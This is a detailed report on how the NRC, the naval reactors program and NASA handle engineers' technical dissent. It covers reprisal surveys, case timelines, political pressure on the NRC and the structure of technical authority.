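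Faster decisions benefit dissenters. One dissenter told the 2002 reviewers that taking more than 60 days sends the message that the issue doesn't matter. Using full-time reviewers also removes one of the main causes of delay that the 2002 reviewers identified, and it needn't cost much. Three people working for 21 days use 63 working days, which cost about $50,000 at the $200,000 salary in the invented cost example, where a review was worth up to $525,000.

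The argument about delay is stronger for non-concurrence than for the DPO, because a non-concurrence normally holds up a document, while a DPO challenges a position that is already in force and stays in force during the review. A DPO can still slow later decisions that depend on the disputed position. But the DPO process was shortened more, from 135 days to at most 21, and it handles technical questions that conversation has failed to settle. King said the changes would not make reviews less thorough. Before the launch, the agency had tried the new process on only two cases, which took an average of 7.5 business days. Both were non-concurrences, so they are weak evidence about how a DPO panel will handle the shorter schedule.

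The screening tool raises a harder problem, because many technical dissents are about how significant a hazard is. If an engineer believes the agency has underestimated a hazard, staff who rank the dissent using the agency's existing estimate will probably rank it low and give it less attention. The agency could avoid this by ranking dissents according to how serious the hazard would be if the engineer were right, but every engineer would then have a reason to describe the worst case. The 2002 reviewers wanted the agency to treat every DPO as a high priority, because delays damage staff attitudes even when the issue is minor.

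### How the process scores on the five protections

| Protection | DPO | Non-concurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Right to speak | Strong | Strong for employees working on the document |
| Independent review | Partial | Weak |
| Reasoned written answer | Strong | Strong if the employee asks for one |
| Place in the record | Partial | Partial |
| Power to stop a decision | None | None, but the document normally waits for the response |

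The DPO process gets only a partial score for independence because the office head who makes the decision is less independent than the panel that advises them. The head of an office that issued a document has a stake in defending it and often has a schedule to keep. Letting the office head decide is practical, since they will have to carry out any change. But a dissenter then gets a ruling from outside the office only on appeal, where there may be no panel. The agency could make the process more independent with little extra effort by sending the panel's report to the head of a different office, or by requiring the executive director to approve any decision that goes against the panel.

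The agency keeps completed DPO files for 30 years. If a document connected with a DPO goes to the commissioners, the file must go with it, and a Federal Register notice must mention any related DPO that is public. A submitter can ask for the file to be made public, but management decides, and the manager who ruled on the dissent has the final say over which parts to release. That manager also decides, after consulting the agency's lawyers, whether to notify a licensing board that is hearing a case on the same issue. If an employee files a non-concurrence and is later persuaded, the official document does not show the disagreement, although the agency keeps the form.

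Neither process lets an employee stop a decision, so a dissenter who is right about a hazard depends on a quick review. A thorough answer in 21 days would be much better for that dissenter than one in 135.

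## What happened to NRC staff who dissented

The NRC's directives prohibit reprisal and promise a reasoned answer, but dissenters can still suffer for filing, and even those who don't may change nothing. The evidence on reprisal comes mostly from surveys with few respondents. Some dissenters reported serious harm, and the agency's inspector general confirmed several complaints. There is less evidence on what dissents achieved, because in 2018 the agency still wasn't tracking which ones had made a difference.

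### What dissenters reported

In 2013, the NRC's Office of Enforcement surveyed employees who had filed non-concurrences. The agency made the results public in 2014, after Senator Edward Markey cited them at a hearing. According to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent*, 75 percent of participants reported poor performance reviews after objecting, 63 percent felt that colleagues or managers had excluded them from work, 25 percent thought they had lost a promotion, and 25 percent reported verbal abuse. Only 32 percent said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

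Government Executive did not give the sample size. Six, five and two people out of eight would be 75, 63 and 25 percent, but no number of people out of eight would be 32 percent. The smallest single group that fits all the figures has 56 members. The questions about specific harms may have gone only to people who had already said they had suffered, though this is only an inference from the arithmetic. If so, the 75 percent would be a share of those people, and the share of all dissenters would be much lower.

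Nuke Power Talk's *NRC and the Non-Concurrence Process* (2014), a blog post that defended the process, repeated the objection that the survey's sample was very small and that unhappy people are the most likely to respond. Both points are fair, but the enforcement office also reported that the inspector general had substantiated several of the claims about poor reviews, so some of the reprisal was real. An NRC spokesman responded to the survey's findings by pointing to a division chief who had objected to a staff paper that January and still had his job, which is weak reassurance for a junior engineer.

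Employees who had filed a DPO gave a much more positive account. The NRC (2014) surveyed the 12 submitters who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said management had heard their views, eight said they had been treated fairly, and six had received an award. These results are probably biased in the opposite direction, toward favorable answers, because the survey left out everyone who had quit or retired, including anyone driven out by reprisal.

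A second DPO survey, in 2016, produced the opposite result and is even harder to interpret. The NRC blacked out the figures, but someone leaked the page to Lochbaum, who published them in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018). Every figure was either 0 or 100 percent, and all the respondents reported negative consequences. Lochbaum acknowledged that "all" might mean one person, but said more than one DPO filer had told him privately that they had reported harm in the survey. Utility Dive repeated the 100 percent result without mentioning that there might have been only one respondent.

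The NRC at first withheld the whole document, then released it with redactions. When Lochbaum appealed the redactions, the NRC replied that the group was "very small" and that many of its members were publicly known, so a finding that all of them felt the same way would reveal each person's answer. The privacy argument is reasonable, but the group is also too small to determine from it how common reprisal is.

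### The 2018 reprisal study

The leaked page came from a study by Renee Pedersen, who had managed the dissent programs for many years. The study makes up most of the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). Pedersen used staff surveys, a focus group from several offices, complaint data and the practices of other organisations. She concluded that employees' perceptions of reprisal might keep them from raising concerns, but that the data did not conclusively show that reprisal was pervasive. According to Lochbaum, she also consulted the employees' union and the offices that handle complaints, and found that there may have been five reports of reprisal in three years. This number is hard to interpret because people who are afraid to dissent may also be afraid to complain.

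Pedersen was at least as interested in the chilling effect, which is people's reluctance to raise concerns because they expect reprisal, whether or not it happens. In her example, an employee's training course is cancelled for unrelated reasons. The employee may take this as punishment for dissenting, and colleagues who hear the story may then keep quiet. If they do, the agency loses the same information as if a manager had retaliated.

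Lochbaum argued that the study's evidence proved more than its stated conclusions. The NRC defined a "chilled work environment" as one where the chilling effect is not isolated, and in the inspector general's 2015 survey only 68 percent of staff said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. One in five had heard of someone in the past year who got a negative reaction after raising a differing view. Lochbaum is right that these answers fit the definition, but most large employers would probably meet it too, so it is a poor test of whether the NRC is unusual.

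### What the rest of the staff expected

The inspector general's surveys go to the whole workforce, so they avoid tiny samples. But they measure what employees expect to happen if they dissent, and most respondents have never filed a formal dissent.

In the 2012 survey, which 2,981 people answered, 15 percent were unwilling to use the DPO program. On another question, 18 percent were worried that using it could affect their careers, and 46 percent were unsure. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) reversed the first figure, stating that only 15 percent would be willing to use the program.

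Lochbaum (2015), in *Chillin' at the NRC*, compared the NRC results with those from Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant that the NRC kept shut until 2004, partly because of its safety culture. At Davis-Besse, 70 percent of workers felt free to raise concerns with management, while 69 percent of NRC staff were willing to use the formal dissent programs. But the questions were different, and someone may be comfortable telling a manager about a problem and still not want to start a formal case.

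In February 2020, 2,132 of 2,802 employees completed the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2020). Scores had fallen since 2015 in all 12 comparable categories, and significantly in nine. The score for the dissent processes fell less than most. Non-supervisors, who are the most likely to need these processes, rated them significantly below the agency average, while senior and middle managers, who decide the cases, rated them at least ten points above it.

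A survey of this kind can't show whether a dissenter's poor review was a punishment, because an engineer who gets along badly with a supervisor may be more likely both to file a dissent and to get a low rating. The agency could learn more by using its personnel records to compare dissenters' ratings and promotions, before and after filing, with those of similar colleagues. Few staff dissent, but several years of non-concurrences might provide enough cases to detect a large effect.

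### The reply to Congress

Congress required the NRC to explain what it was doing about Pedersen's study. In its *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*, written in early 2019, the agency emphasised that the study was not a consensus product and did not represent the NRC's final conclusions, but it had taken up seven of the nine recommendations. It was planning a month-long publicity campaign for the dissent programs and yearly whistleblower training for supervisors. It had also decided to create an advisory group on differing views, but had not yet formed it.

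The agency had done less about reprisal. Pedersen's study had proposed asking all employees whether they believed they had experienced reprisal. The NRC responded by reviewing earlier surveys and suggesting questions for the inspector general's next one, which was then postponed by a year. The agency also planned a neutral fact-finding process for employees who alleged retaliation, with a decision on how to set it up due in June 2019.

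In 1978, the people the NRC consulted said the most important step was to check on dissenters afterwards. Four decades later, the agency was still choosing a method for doing this, and the one it was considering would begin only when an employee made an allegation. In a routine check, someone would review the dissenter's record after a year or two without waiting for a complaint.

Employees have some reason to hesitate before complaining to a manager. *NRC and Safety Culture*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, quotes an account of a focus group in one NRC region whose participants had used the Open Door Policy to discuss problems they had with their immediate supervisors. In every case they described, someone told the supervisor, who promptly confronted the employee.

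### How many dissents, and how many succeeded

Formal dissent is rare. The NRC counted 28 DPOs from 2004 to late 2014, or two or three a year. In the NRC's *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment*, the chart axes stop at 25 non-concurrences a year, for 2007 to 2019, and at ten DPOs a year. In 2026, Nuclear News reported ten cases a year or fewer, which compares with thousands of agency decisions.

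A low number of filings could mean that staff settle most disagreements informally, or that they are afraid to file. The people interviewed for *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review for the Office of Enforcement, widely agreed that the number of filings does not measure success because it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons.

The record of results is incomplete:

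| Period | Cases | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 to 2001 | 47 filings under the old two-stage system | Reviewers judged that 13 had contributed enough to deserve recognition |
| 2004 to 2014 | 28 DPOs | 24 decisions and one withdrawal; seven of nine submitters surveyed said the process added value to the decision |
| 2016 to 2018 | Not published as a total | Harrison recommended that the agency start tracking which dissents made a positive difference |

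The NRC did not report how many of the 24 decisions favoured the submitter, so none of these figures is a success rate. A dissenter can also lose and still cause the agency to rewrite its guidance. The NRC could easily record, for each case, whether the decision changed, whether the reasons for it changed and whether any follow-up work resulted.

Harrison's interviewees generally agreed that the agency would keep both processes even if no dissent ever changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing, which fits the argument from fairness. That is a respectable reason to keep the processes, but it also makes it easier to neglect whether they work. Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about the programs and found that people who had filed dissents worried mainly about effectiveness, while managers who had ruled on dissents worried mainly about the resources the programs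 used.

### The Palo Verde generator

Troy Pruett won most of the points in his Palo Verde dissents but lost the case. Pruett, a senior manager with nearly 25 years at the NRC, oversaw its resident inspectors at Palo Verde and other plants in its western region. He filed two differing professional opinions (DPOs), arguing that the approvals to run the reactor for 21 and then 62 days with a broken generator did not follow the agency's regulations, procedures and practices.

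The panel had four members, one from Pruett's list and three whom management chose. It reported on 5 June 2017. Lochbaum summarised its 18 observations, several of which supported Pruett:

- The staff had not independently checked the owner's risk calculation before the first approval.
- The calculation assumed that no other safety equipment would be out of service for testing or maintenance while the generator was broken.
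- The staff's own guidance told them not to review requests for more than 14 days, and they did not explain why they had departed from it.
- In 2015 the NRC had refused a similar 65-day request from the D.C. Cook plant, citing the same guidance, and the panel could find no discernible difference between the two requests.

A majority of the panel concluded that staff in the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation were right to approve both requests. The office's director issued a decision on 28 June, and the NRC published the file on 21 July.

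Lochbaum found the majority's conclusion incomprehensible and pointed out that management had picked three of the panel's four members. His suspicion is understandable, but the panel also recorded 18 criticisms and suggestions, which a group trying to protect management would be unlikely to do. Its conclusion is also consistent, because staff guidance is not law and reviewers can depart from it and still reach a safe decision. The risk calculation is the weak point in this defence, because an optimistic assumption about the remaining equipment affects whether the decision was safe, not just whether it followed procedure.

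By the time the panel reported, the 62 days had run out, so even a decision entirely in Pruett's favor could no longer have affected the reactor. The dissents could still change the agency's guidance, and the panel recommended several additions, including guidance on long equipment outages and on whether to set a maximum length for them.

### The sump debris dissent

In 2008 an NRC employee named Architzel challenged the agency's plan for closing Generic Safety Issue 191. A generic safety issue is a potential hazard that affects many plants. This one concerned pressurised-water reactors. After a large pipe breaks inside the containment building, pumps must recirculate the spilled water from a sump at the bottom of the building to keep the fuel cool, but insulation torn loose by the break could clog the strainers that protect the pumps.

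The listing in the NRC's *DPO-2008-001* (2010) makes it possible to follow the case from one stage to the next.

| Date | Step | Days since filing |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2008 | Architzel files the DPO | 0 |
| 4 November 2008 | The office director appoints a panel | 29 |
| 19 March 2009 | The panel reports | 164 |
| 27 May 2009 | The office director decides | 233 |
| 23 June 2009 | Architzel appeals | 260 |
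| 20 November 2009 | The executive director for operations rules on the appeal | 410 |

The panel alone took 135 days, longer than the 2002 reviewers wanted an entire case to take. The director then took more than two months to act on a 12-page report, and the appeal took another 150 days. The NRC released the file to the public in June 2010, twenty months after Architzel filed.

These dates show delays at every stage, so speeding up the panel alone would not have been enough. Under the March 2026 deadlines, a decision that took 233 calendar days in this case should take at most 21 business days. The dates are not evidence about who was right.

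### The complaint that dissents take too long

Former senior officials have complained about the same delays from management's side. In June 2025 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which wants new reactors licensed faster, held a closed workshop for former NRC staff and interviewed some who could not attend. Lutz and Cole (2025) reported the discussion in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*. The participants included five former commissioners and four former executive directors for operations, but only one former NRC engineer.

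They said that a DPO could take years and drew people away from more important safety work, and that the agency had historically given every DPO equal weight regardless of risk. Some thought cases dragged on because managers lacked the technical knowledge to settle them. Others had noticed that some filers only wanted the agency to record their view. Lutz and Cole recommended narrowing each dissent at the outset and offering ways to resolve it early.

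The group's membership explains the emphasis, since people who have spent their careers deciding dissents notice the burdens they create, as Harrison had already found. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC, hears mostly from employees who are unhappy with the agency. Neither group sees a representative sample of cases. They still disagree less than one might expect. Nobody at the workshop is reported as wanting to abolish the process, and one participant said, "I shudder to think about what would happen if you didn't have a DPO."

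The Architzel case supports the complaint about time. The claim that most dissents concern minor issues is harder to assess because the only published evidence for it is the opinions of managers and former managers.

### Pressure from above in 2025 and 2026

The surveys asked about fear of supervisors and colleagues, but since 2025 NRC staff have had another reason to keep quiet, because the White House has taken a direct interest in what the agency decides. Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, required what the NRC describes as a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance. The following month, President Trump became the first president to fire an NRC commissioner when he removed Christopher Hanson, who had spoken publicly about the importance of the agency's independence. Trump's team said that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction."

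The news organisation ProPublica counted 443 people leaving the NRC and 57 joining it between January 2025 and mid-February 2026. Losses were especially heavy in reactor and materials safety and among staff with ten or more years of experience. These departures make it harder to find knowledgeable, independent members for dissent panels.

Officials also told ProPublica that some staff were afraid they would lose their jobs if they voiced dissenting views. One who was working on the new rules said that colleagues "think twice" before raising something the industry or the White House might dislike. These accounts come from a few anonymous people, and there is no survey from the period to compare with the 2020 results. They are plausible, though, since even the two Democratic commissioners told a Senate committee in September 2025 that the president might fire them at any time.

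The agency's leaders describe the same year as a success. An NRC (2026) press release marking the order's first anniversary credited the order with "historic licensing firsts" and with building the agency for speed without sacrificing safety. Some observers think critics exaggerate how independent the NRC used to be. Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* points out that the rest of the government has always had some oversight of the NRC, and argues that the agency most needs independence from the industry. But an employee who fears dismissal has the same reason to stay silent even if the president's control is lawful.

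The rule changes also weaken DPO appeals. Mike King, who normally hears these appeals as executive director for operations, sits on the steering committee that oversees the changes, according to ProPublica. An engineer who disputes a position resulting from the revision could therefore be appealing to one of the officials in charge of it. The agency could avoid this by having someone outside the committee hear those cases.

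Members of Congress have tried to find out how much dissent there has been. In a September 2026 letter, which the Senate Appropriations Committee published, Murray and Kaptur gave the NRC 15 days to supply the dissents on the rule changes, guidance, oversight and the agency's reorganisation, along with the relevant ACRS letters and the commissioners' votes. A complete set would be more informative than the DPO files that management has agreed to publish, but it would still leave out the objections that employees decided not to file.

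## Technical authority in the naval reactors program

In the naval reactors program, the person making a decision needs the engineers' agreement before acting. A letter approving a design change goes out only after the engineers responsible for every affected part have agreed to it, or after the program's director has ruled on their objections. This gives engineers far more power than the NRC's differing professional opinions do, because an NRC engineer who objects to a decision has to persuade the people who made it. But the director can overrule any of the engineers, and is also responsible for the reactors' cost and schedule.

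### What technical authority means

Technical authority is the power to set and waive technical requirements, held by people who are not responsible for schedule or cost. The power to waive matters as much as the power to set, because a requirement that a project manager can waive is only a goal. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) argues for this separation on the grounds that program managers are naturally sensitive to cost and schedule, while the owners of technical requirements care more about safety and rigour.

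A project manager under a technical authority still has choices. NASA (2003), a report comparing NASA's practices with the Navy's, quotes the Navy's rule for submarine work outside the reactor, which has program managers "select from among technically acceptable alternatives" that the technical authorities have identified. For example, a manager can pick the cheaper of two acceptable valves but not one that the engineers have rejected.

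It is easy to mistake other safeguards for technical authority, because the same engineers often do several of these jobs.

| Role | What the person can do | What a manager who disagrees can do |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Recommend a course | Ignore the recommendation |
| Auditor | Compare the work with the requirement and report any gap | Dispute the finding, or fix the work |
| Dissenter | Ask for a decision to change | Reject the objection, usually with reasons |
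| Technical authority | Set the requirement, and refuse changes and waivers | Choose another acceptable option, or appeal to a higher official |

In the naval program, engineers who own a requirement also join the teams that audit it. The program's site representatives can stop unsafe work. If one shuts down a training reactor, the reactor cannot restart until the director agrees, as a program official explained at the *Public Meeting* (2003) of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the Energy Department's weapons sites. Stopping work enforces an existing requirement without changing it.

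The program's reactor safety section has no special veto. It reviews proposals and agrees or disagrees with them like any other section. The program's reasoning is that the engineer who writes a proposal must answer for its safety, and could more easily stop worrying about it if a separate office had the last word. This is reasonable where every section is technically strong, but in an organisation whose engineering managers were weak or in a hurry, a safety office without a veto could only advise them.

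### One director, two departments

President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 on 1 February 1982, as Rickover retired after almost 34 years in charge. The order puts one person in charge of the program in both the Navy and the Department of Energy (Reagan Library, 1982). The director can be a civilian or a naval officer but must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. The President approves the appointment, which lasts eight years unless the Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy agree to end or extend it. The Columbia board overstated this protection by calling the term a minimum of eight years.

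A Navy secretary who is angry about the cost of a safety decision therefore cannot act alone to remove the director. The order gives less protection against a president, who can pressure both secretaries or dismiss them.

A president can normally revoke a predecessor's executive order, but not this one, because Congress wrote it into law in 1984 and confirmed it in 1999 and again in December 2025. Under the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), the order remains in force "until changed by law". The NRC's staff have less protection of this kind, since the White House has used executive orders to push for a rewrite of their rules.

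The director is responsible for a reactor from research to disposal. *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science* (Bowman, 2003) lists design, procurement, construction, testing, operating procedures, training, refuelling and maintenance among Bowman's duties as director. S1W, the land-based prototype of Nautilus's reactor, shows how long these duties can last. Construction in Idaho began around 1950, and Admiral William Houston, the current director, told a Senate subcommittee that the Energy Department had finished removing the plant and returned the site to the program (Houston, 2026, *Statement of Admiral William Houston*). Few project managers expect to deal with the consequences of a shortcut decades later, but the program asks its engineers to treat each decision as one they will own for their whole careers, and many stay long enough to do so.

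The organisation is also unusually flat. In 2003 it had about 380 people at headquarters, including 300 engineers. The 25 section heads and the heads of field offices and contractors, about 40 people in total, reported directly to the director. Field office heads and contractors spoke privately with the director at least every two weeks, and the captains of nuclear ships wrote to him every quarter, or every month while their ships were in maintenance. To hide a problem, a middle manager would have had to silence several people who wrote to the director separately.

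### How the program settles a technical question

Suppose that one of the program's two laboratories, Bettis and Knolls, wants to change a pump. NASA described the steps in detail.

1. The laboratory writes a recommendation without first finding out what headquarters would like to hear. If any of its own experts disagree, the recommendation has to include their opinion and the reasons for not following it.
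2. At headquarters, the engineer responsible for the pump collects comments, decides on an answer and writes the letter. This engineer may be three levels below the director.
3. The engineer sends copies of the letter to everyone who has to agree with it. The program calls this "tissuing", after the thin paper of the copies. A pink copy goes to the director, who can put the letter on hold.
4. Each reviewing engineer considers whether the change is acceptable in that engineer's own discipline and whether it makes sense as a whole.
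5. If the engineers and their section heads cannot agree, those who object write a dissent. The director discusses the proposal and the dissent with them, and then either orders more work or decides.

An author who substantially changes the letter after people have agreed to it has to go back to them. The laboratory should also object if it thinks the answer from headquarters is technically wrong. Staff cannot take any of these actions by email.

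The fourth step gives engineers more freedom than an NRC dissent panel has. A panel must keep to an agreed summary of the issues, while a naval materials engineer can object to something outside their specialty, such as the pump's electrical supply. This makes reviewers more likely to notice problems that fall between specialties.

The naval engineer also has the advantage of dissenting before the letter goes out, as an NRC employee does with a non-concurrence. The engineer does not have to start a separate case or find a special form. Disagreeing is part of reviewing a letter, so it probably singles a person out less than filing a DPO does.

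The naval process is not clearly stronger on the other protections. Dissents are made in writing, but NASA did not describe any duty on the director to answer them in writing. A dissent gets an independent review only if the director asks for one, which the director can do by giving the question to the other laboratory. There is no appeal to a higher technical official. Because most of the program's technical requirements are secret, outsiders can rarely check the reasoning.

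At the 2003 hearing, a member of the Safety Board's staff asked why requiring so many approvals did not create a huge bottleneck. Storm Kauffman, who ran the reactor safety section, answered that staff put urgent fleet problems first. He described a circuit fault that engineers evaluated in about 36 hours. They restricted how crews could operate the plant, then developed a permanent fix. If people still disagree in an urgent case, he said, the program sometimes takes the more conservative course and relaxes it after further study.

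A temporary restriction is a good answer to the worry that dissenters can hold up decisions, because it protects the ship while the argument continues. This works only where a cautious interim option exists and is not too burdensome. A submarine can often run with a restriction on one circuit, but some decisions, such as whether to launch a spacecraft, have no such option.

### When nobody disagrees

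If nobody offers a differing opinion, the program's managers have to make sure that someone examines the issue critically. Frank Bowman, the director from 1996 to 2004, said he was uncomfortable when he heard no differing opinions on an important decision. Kauffman told the Safety Board that Bowman often could not believe it when staff reported that everyone agreed.

Rickover expected his staff to be able to argue "for opposing viewpoints as well as for their own", and he wanted important issues put in writing, because people notice weaknesses on the page that they miss in conversation. An engineer who argues a view on request is closer to a devil's advocate than to a sincere dissenter, but the program uses such arguments only to supplement the real disagreements that its reviews bring out.

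Under a practice Rickover began, naval officers at headquarters wear civilian clothes, so that an ensign who is an expert on materials can argue with a captain who isn't. This is an easy way to reduce the effect of rank seen in the bomber-crew experiment, but it cannot hide the director's rank.

These accounts come from the program itself. NASA based its description on meetings and training sessions, and a naval reactors official signed the report to confirm its accuracy. NASA did not report how often engineers write dissents or how often the director accepts one. Kauffman said that most minority opinions that reach the director concern very minor differences. Engineers may settle the serious disputes earlier, which is how the process should work, or people with the same training may rarely disagree seriously.

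### Rickover's methods and his critics

Rickover sometimes overruled engineers who urged caution. In June 1953 they planned to run the S1W prototype at full power for 24 hours, but he ordered them to continue for about four days, long enough for a submarine to cross the Atlantic. Instruments became unreliable, a pump began to whine and a condenser tube failed. Edwin Kintner, the naval officer in charge at the site, later wrote in *The Atlantic* that he had told Rickover he could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety, and that others had urged Rickover to stop. Rickover replied that if the plant had a serious limit, he wanted to find out then, and the plant completed the run.

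The result doesn't prove that Rickover was right to continue. His decision was easier to defend than it would have been at sea, because the plant was a prototype in the Idaho desert, built to find out what would fail. Still, Kintner's objection had no effect, and there was nobody above Rickover with the same technical knowledge who could have reviewed it.

Thomas Beckett, the program's deputy director, told the Safety Board another story about the same reactor. The designers had given it so many automatic safety shutdowns that it would not stay running, so Rickover disabled some of them. Beckett gave this as an example of sensible balance, and it may well have been. It also shows that a technical authority is free to relax a requirement, and that outsiders depend on its judgement when it does.

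Rickover could also give up an approach he had supported, as he did with Seawolf's sodium-cooled reactor, but its leaking steam generators were harder to dismiss than an engineer's objection.

Rickover's independence annoyed the Navy. In *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, Rickover (1979) told a House subcommittee that his views did not necessarily reflect those of his superiors. Elmo Zumwalt, the Navy's senior officer in the early 1970s, complained that Rickover ran the program as his own domain. Candidates for the program described humiliating interviews in which he tested how they behaved under pressure. His defenders replied that the technology left little room for error and that he had to find out who would tell him the truth. But frightening interviews may also select people who are good at pleasing the interviewer.

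Rickover's last years showed what can go wrong when one expert keeps control for decades. In July 1981, at age 81, he was in charge of a test on the new submarine La Jolla when the crew briefly lost control of its depth, and the Navy blamed his actions. John Lehman, the Navy secretary, already wanted him to retire, and Rickover left the following January. The eight-year term in Reagan's order protects directors, since it is long enough for them to outlast most secretaries, but it also limits their control by giving the government a regular occasion to choose someone new.

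### What the safety record can prove

By 2003 the program had developed 27 plant designs and installed them in 210 ships. Those ships had travelled about 128 million miles, and the program had accumulated more than 5,400 reactor-years of operation. The Columbia board gave a slightly different total of more than 5,500 reactor-years, without a reactor accident.

A record of zero accidents sets an upper limit on the accident rate, but not a very low one. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate, then zero accidents in n reactor-years means, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below about 3/n. For the program's 5,400 reactor-years, that limit is one accident in 1,800 reactor-years. The program had 103 reactors in 2003, so a rate just under the limit would still produce an accident about every 17 years. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000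 reactor-years, a benchmark the NRC has long used for severe damage to a reactor core, would require about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident. At 103 reactors, the program would need more than two centuries after 2003 to reach that total.

The true rate is probably well below the limit, judging by other evidence. Serious accidents usually follow smaller failures, which are more frequent and so easier to measure. In 1991 the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, reviewed more than 1,700 of about 12,000 event reports from the program's land-based prototypes. According to NASA, it found mostly insignificant events, such as blown fuses, loose wires and mistakes during training. Program staff wrote the reports, but the investigators had full access to the program's people and records.

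A naval reactor-year also differs from a year at a power station. A warship's reactor spends much of its life at low power or shut down in port, but it changes power far more often. The count covers only reactor accidents, so it excludes the losses of the nuclear submarines Thresher in 1963 and Scorpion in 1968. The Navy concluded that Thresher had probably flooded through a failed pipe and that its reactor had then shut down, leaving it without enough power to reach the surface. If so, the crew died even though the reactor shut down as designed. Rickover's program afterwards shortened the time needed to restart a reactor. Kauffman told the Safety Board that the program has to balance the safety of the reactor, the ship, the crew and the public, and that one set of requirements cannot satisfy all four.

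The Soviet navy had several serious accidents with submarine reactors, including a 1961 coolant leak on the K-19 that gave eight crew members fatal doses of radiation. The contrast with the American record is good evidence that the American program did something right. But it is weak evidence that technical authority was the reason, because the Soviet program differed in its design margins, manufacturing quality and haste as well as in who could overrule its engineers.

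### Protected from outside, decided by one person inside

The Columbia board cited the naval reactors program as a case of separating technical authority from program management. NASA concluded that the program was organised more like the space shuttle program than like the Navy's submarine safety program, because its project officers and technical sections report to the same director. The board's description is accurate below the director, because neither a project officer who wants a part sooner nor a shipbuilding manager elsewhere in the Navy can overrule the engineers. NASA's is accurate at the top, where the director answers for safety, cost and delivery, so the program does not meet the definition of technical authority at that level.

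The program's defenders see an advantage in this, because a director who answers for everything cannot blame a safety office for delays or a project manager for accidents. The director is also an engineer, and so are the people arguing for the schedule. NASA's visitors were surprised that even the head of public affairs had technical training. A manager who understands why a weld needs another inspection is more likely to accept the delay. Beckett told the Safety Board that the safest reactor is one that is shut down, but that it is not very productive, and he did not claim that the program was free of pressure.

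If the director is wrong, though, there are few ways to find out. The NRC and its advisory committee on reactor safeguards review new plant designs, and NASA described these reviews as the only regular outside assessment of the plants' safety. They do not cover the thousands of letters that follow. The program also writes the requirements it has to meet. Beckett said that the program usually refused waivers, and that when one did seem justified, the requirement had often been too narrow and the program broadened it instead. Rewriting a bad requirement is better than granting exceptions to it year after year, but it means that a small number of waivers is weak evidence that the program rarely relaxes its requirements.

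The engineers may also share blind spots. The program hires most of them straight from college, the director interviews every candidate for headquarters, and all attend the same six-month school. This produces people who understand each other and the reactors, but it probably also makes their errors more alike, so five signatures on a letter are weaker evidence than five independent opinions.

Some of the praise from outside has the same problem. Kauffman noted that past and present members and staff of the Safety Board had worked in the program. One of them, vice chairman A. J. Eggenberger, had been a contractor to the program for 12 years. He later became chairman, and in a letter to the director he commended the program for the example it set in technical competence (Eggenberger, 2007). He knew the program well enough to judge it, but he was not a detached observer.

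A modest change would address much of this without weakening the engineers' authority. Anyone whose dissent on reactor safety reached the director could have the right to a review by a few outside experts with security clearances, whose report would go to both secretaries. The director would still make the decision. The NRC's advisory committee already reviews the program's new designs, so secrecy does not seem to rule out such a review.

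### What the model relies on

The program's authority over its engineering depends on conditions that few other organisations share:

- A mature technology: since giving up sodium, the program has built only pressurised-water reactors. Its requirements contain more than 50 years of lessons, so its engineers usually know which limits matter and can write requirements that designers can meet.
- Time to respond: the designs have large safety margins, and NASA noted that failures in them are unlikely to lead quickly to major damage. Failures on the space shuttle could become catastrophic much faster.
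- A single customer: the Navy cannot buy its reactors from a more lenient supplier. The laboratories work only for the program and receive a fixed fee with no bonus for finishing early, so they gain little by cutting corners. Shipbuilders do have incentives on schedule and cost.
- Selected and trained staff: headquarters engineers commit to five years, after which the program keeps the best. Houston still interviews hundreds of officer candidates himself, but he told the Senate that it is increasingly hard to attract and keep skilled people because other employers want them too.
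- One owner for the standard and the product: the people who write a requirement also see how the equipment performs at sea, and they correct the requirement when it proves wrong. The price is that the program judges its own work.

Bowman made a similar point to Congress after Columbia. He said that an organisation could not create this culture overnight or by issuing directives, and that it took consistent leadership and personal commitment from everyone involved.

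## Technical authority at NASA, in submarine safety and at the Energy Department

Other organisations have tried to keep technical decisions away from people who answer for schedule and cost. The Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, has the strictest separation, but it covers only a narrow set of hazards. NASA requires its technical officials to agree to major safety risks, but the final decision belongs to an administrator who also wants missions to fly. The Energy Department relies more on dissent than on technical authority, and most of the people who might dissent work for contractors.

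### What went wrong before Columbia's loss

A piece of insulating foam knocked a hole in the space shuttle Columbia's left wing during launch in January 2003, and hot gas entered through it on re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that when managers refused to get images of the damage, engineers had to prove the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The board thought managers should have demanded proof that the shuttle was safe.

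The engineers' doubts also weakened as they moved up the management chain. By one estimate, the foam was 640 times larger than the samples used for their damage model, but they put this at the bottom of a slide with "conservatism" in its title. They briefed mission staff for 40 minutes, but the managers running the flight got a three-minute version. Worried e-mails from engineers at two NASA centres never reached those managers.

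The shuttle program bought the services of NASA's safety staff and so decided how much review to buy. The program could also waive its own requirements. It tracked 4,222 hazards that could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without a review.

After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission recommended that NASA create a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and safety staff at the field centres still got most of their funding from the programs they checked.

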